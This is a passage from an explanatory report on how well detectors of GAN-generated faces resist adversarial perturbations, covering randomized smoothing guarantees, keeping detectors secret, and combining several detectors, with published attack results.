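| One grey level in every value | 1.52 | No |
| Eight grey levels in every value | 12.2 | No |

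The guarantee would therefore rule out Carlini and Farid's subtlest attacks on any fake that the smoothed detector labels correctly with p = 0.99, but it would not cover changing every pixel value by one grey level, which is still practically invisible.

A larger radius needs either a higher p or more noise. The defender cannot calculate p exactly, so they have to estimate a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. If 10,000 copies all received the same label, the limit would be 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, giving a radius of 0.80. To reach 1.52 with σ = 0.25, the defender would need more than ten billion copies. Alternatively, they could raise σ to about 0.65, a standard deviation of 167 grey levels.

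That much noise would probably hide the evidence that a GAN-face detector needs. Even for objects, which have large, obvious shapes, accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, but this may not help a detector that relies on faint traces in the finest detail.

Smoothing also takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and has a small chance, usually kept below 0.1%, of certifying an image wrongly, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing method.

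Researchers have adapted smoothing to a related task, recognising copies of known images. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) enlarges the guaranteed radius by combining smoothing with a small change that the owner makes to the original picture before publishing it. A detector of GAN faces could not use that change, because the forger supplies the picture and there is no trusted original to prepare.

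### Keeping the detector secret

A company can withhold its detector's weights, architecture and training data. This can greatly reduce the success rate of a single attempt, but it helps less against many attempts. In tests by Mamede and colleagues, a perturbation made with one surrogate model seldom fooled the detector, but at least one of the many perturbed versions of each fake usually did.

Secrecy only partly protected the commercial detector HIVE. In the test by Mavali and colleagues, which used perturbations computed on four public detectors, HIVE detected 99% of the fakes before the attack, 62% after changes of 4 grey levels and 30% after changes of 8, with false alarms held at 5%. Much of that drop came from real photographs that HIVE scored as fake once they were altered, which raised the threshold needed to hold false alarms at 5%. On the Chameleon images, at the threshold that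 HIVE recommends, it still detected 72% of the fakes at 4 levels and 82% at 8, so most attempts to pass off one of those fakes as real would have failed.

Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the weights or the random numbers used for a particular image. But they argue that a convincing test should assume the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can submit queries. A detector's design is also hard to keep secret when so many detectors start from public networks such as CLIP.

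### Combining several detectors

A website could run several detectors and reject an image if any of them labels it fake. Mixing CLIP-based and convolutional detectors could help against an attacker who has only one kind, because De Rosa and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between the two.

An attacker who has the whole group can compute one perturbation against all of it, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with several surrogates. Suppose the group consists of detectors like the toy detector, each with a logit of +4 for the fake, and the signs of their weights are unrelated. An attacker who follows the majority sign for each input then needs a change of 1.4 grey levels for three detectors and 2.2 for seven, compared with 0.68 for one. Even with unrelated detectors, the attacker would therefore stay well within the common budget of 8 levels.

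Tests on classifiers of small colour photographs point the same way. Tramèr and colleagues attacked three defences that combined several networks:

| How the networks differed | Accuracy under attack, as reported by the developers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training encouraged them to disagree about the wrong classes | 48% | 0% |
| Each learned a different way of dividing the classes into two groups | 57% | under 5% |
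| Each stored its numbers with a different precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The new attack on the last of these used a smaller budget than the developers had used. The main problem with the original tests of the networks trained to disagree was that they stopped too soon. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different type of attack eliminated the rest. Averaging the outputs of the networks with different precision and running PGD was enough to defeat that defence.

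Rejecting an image whenever any detector flags it also increases false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of photographs and their mistakes are independent, two detectors together flag 10% and seven flag 30%. To keep the total at 5%, each of the seven could flag at most 0.7%, and at that stricter threshold each would miss more fakes even without an attack.
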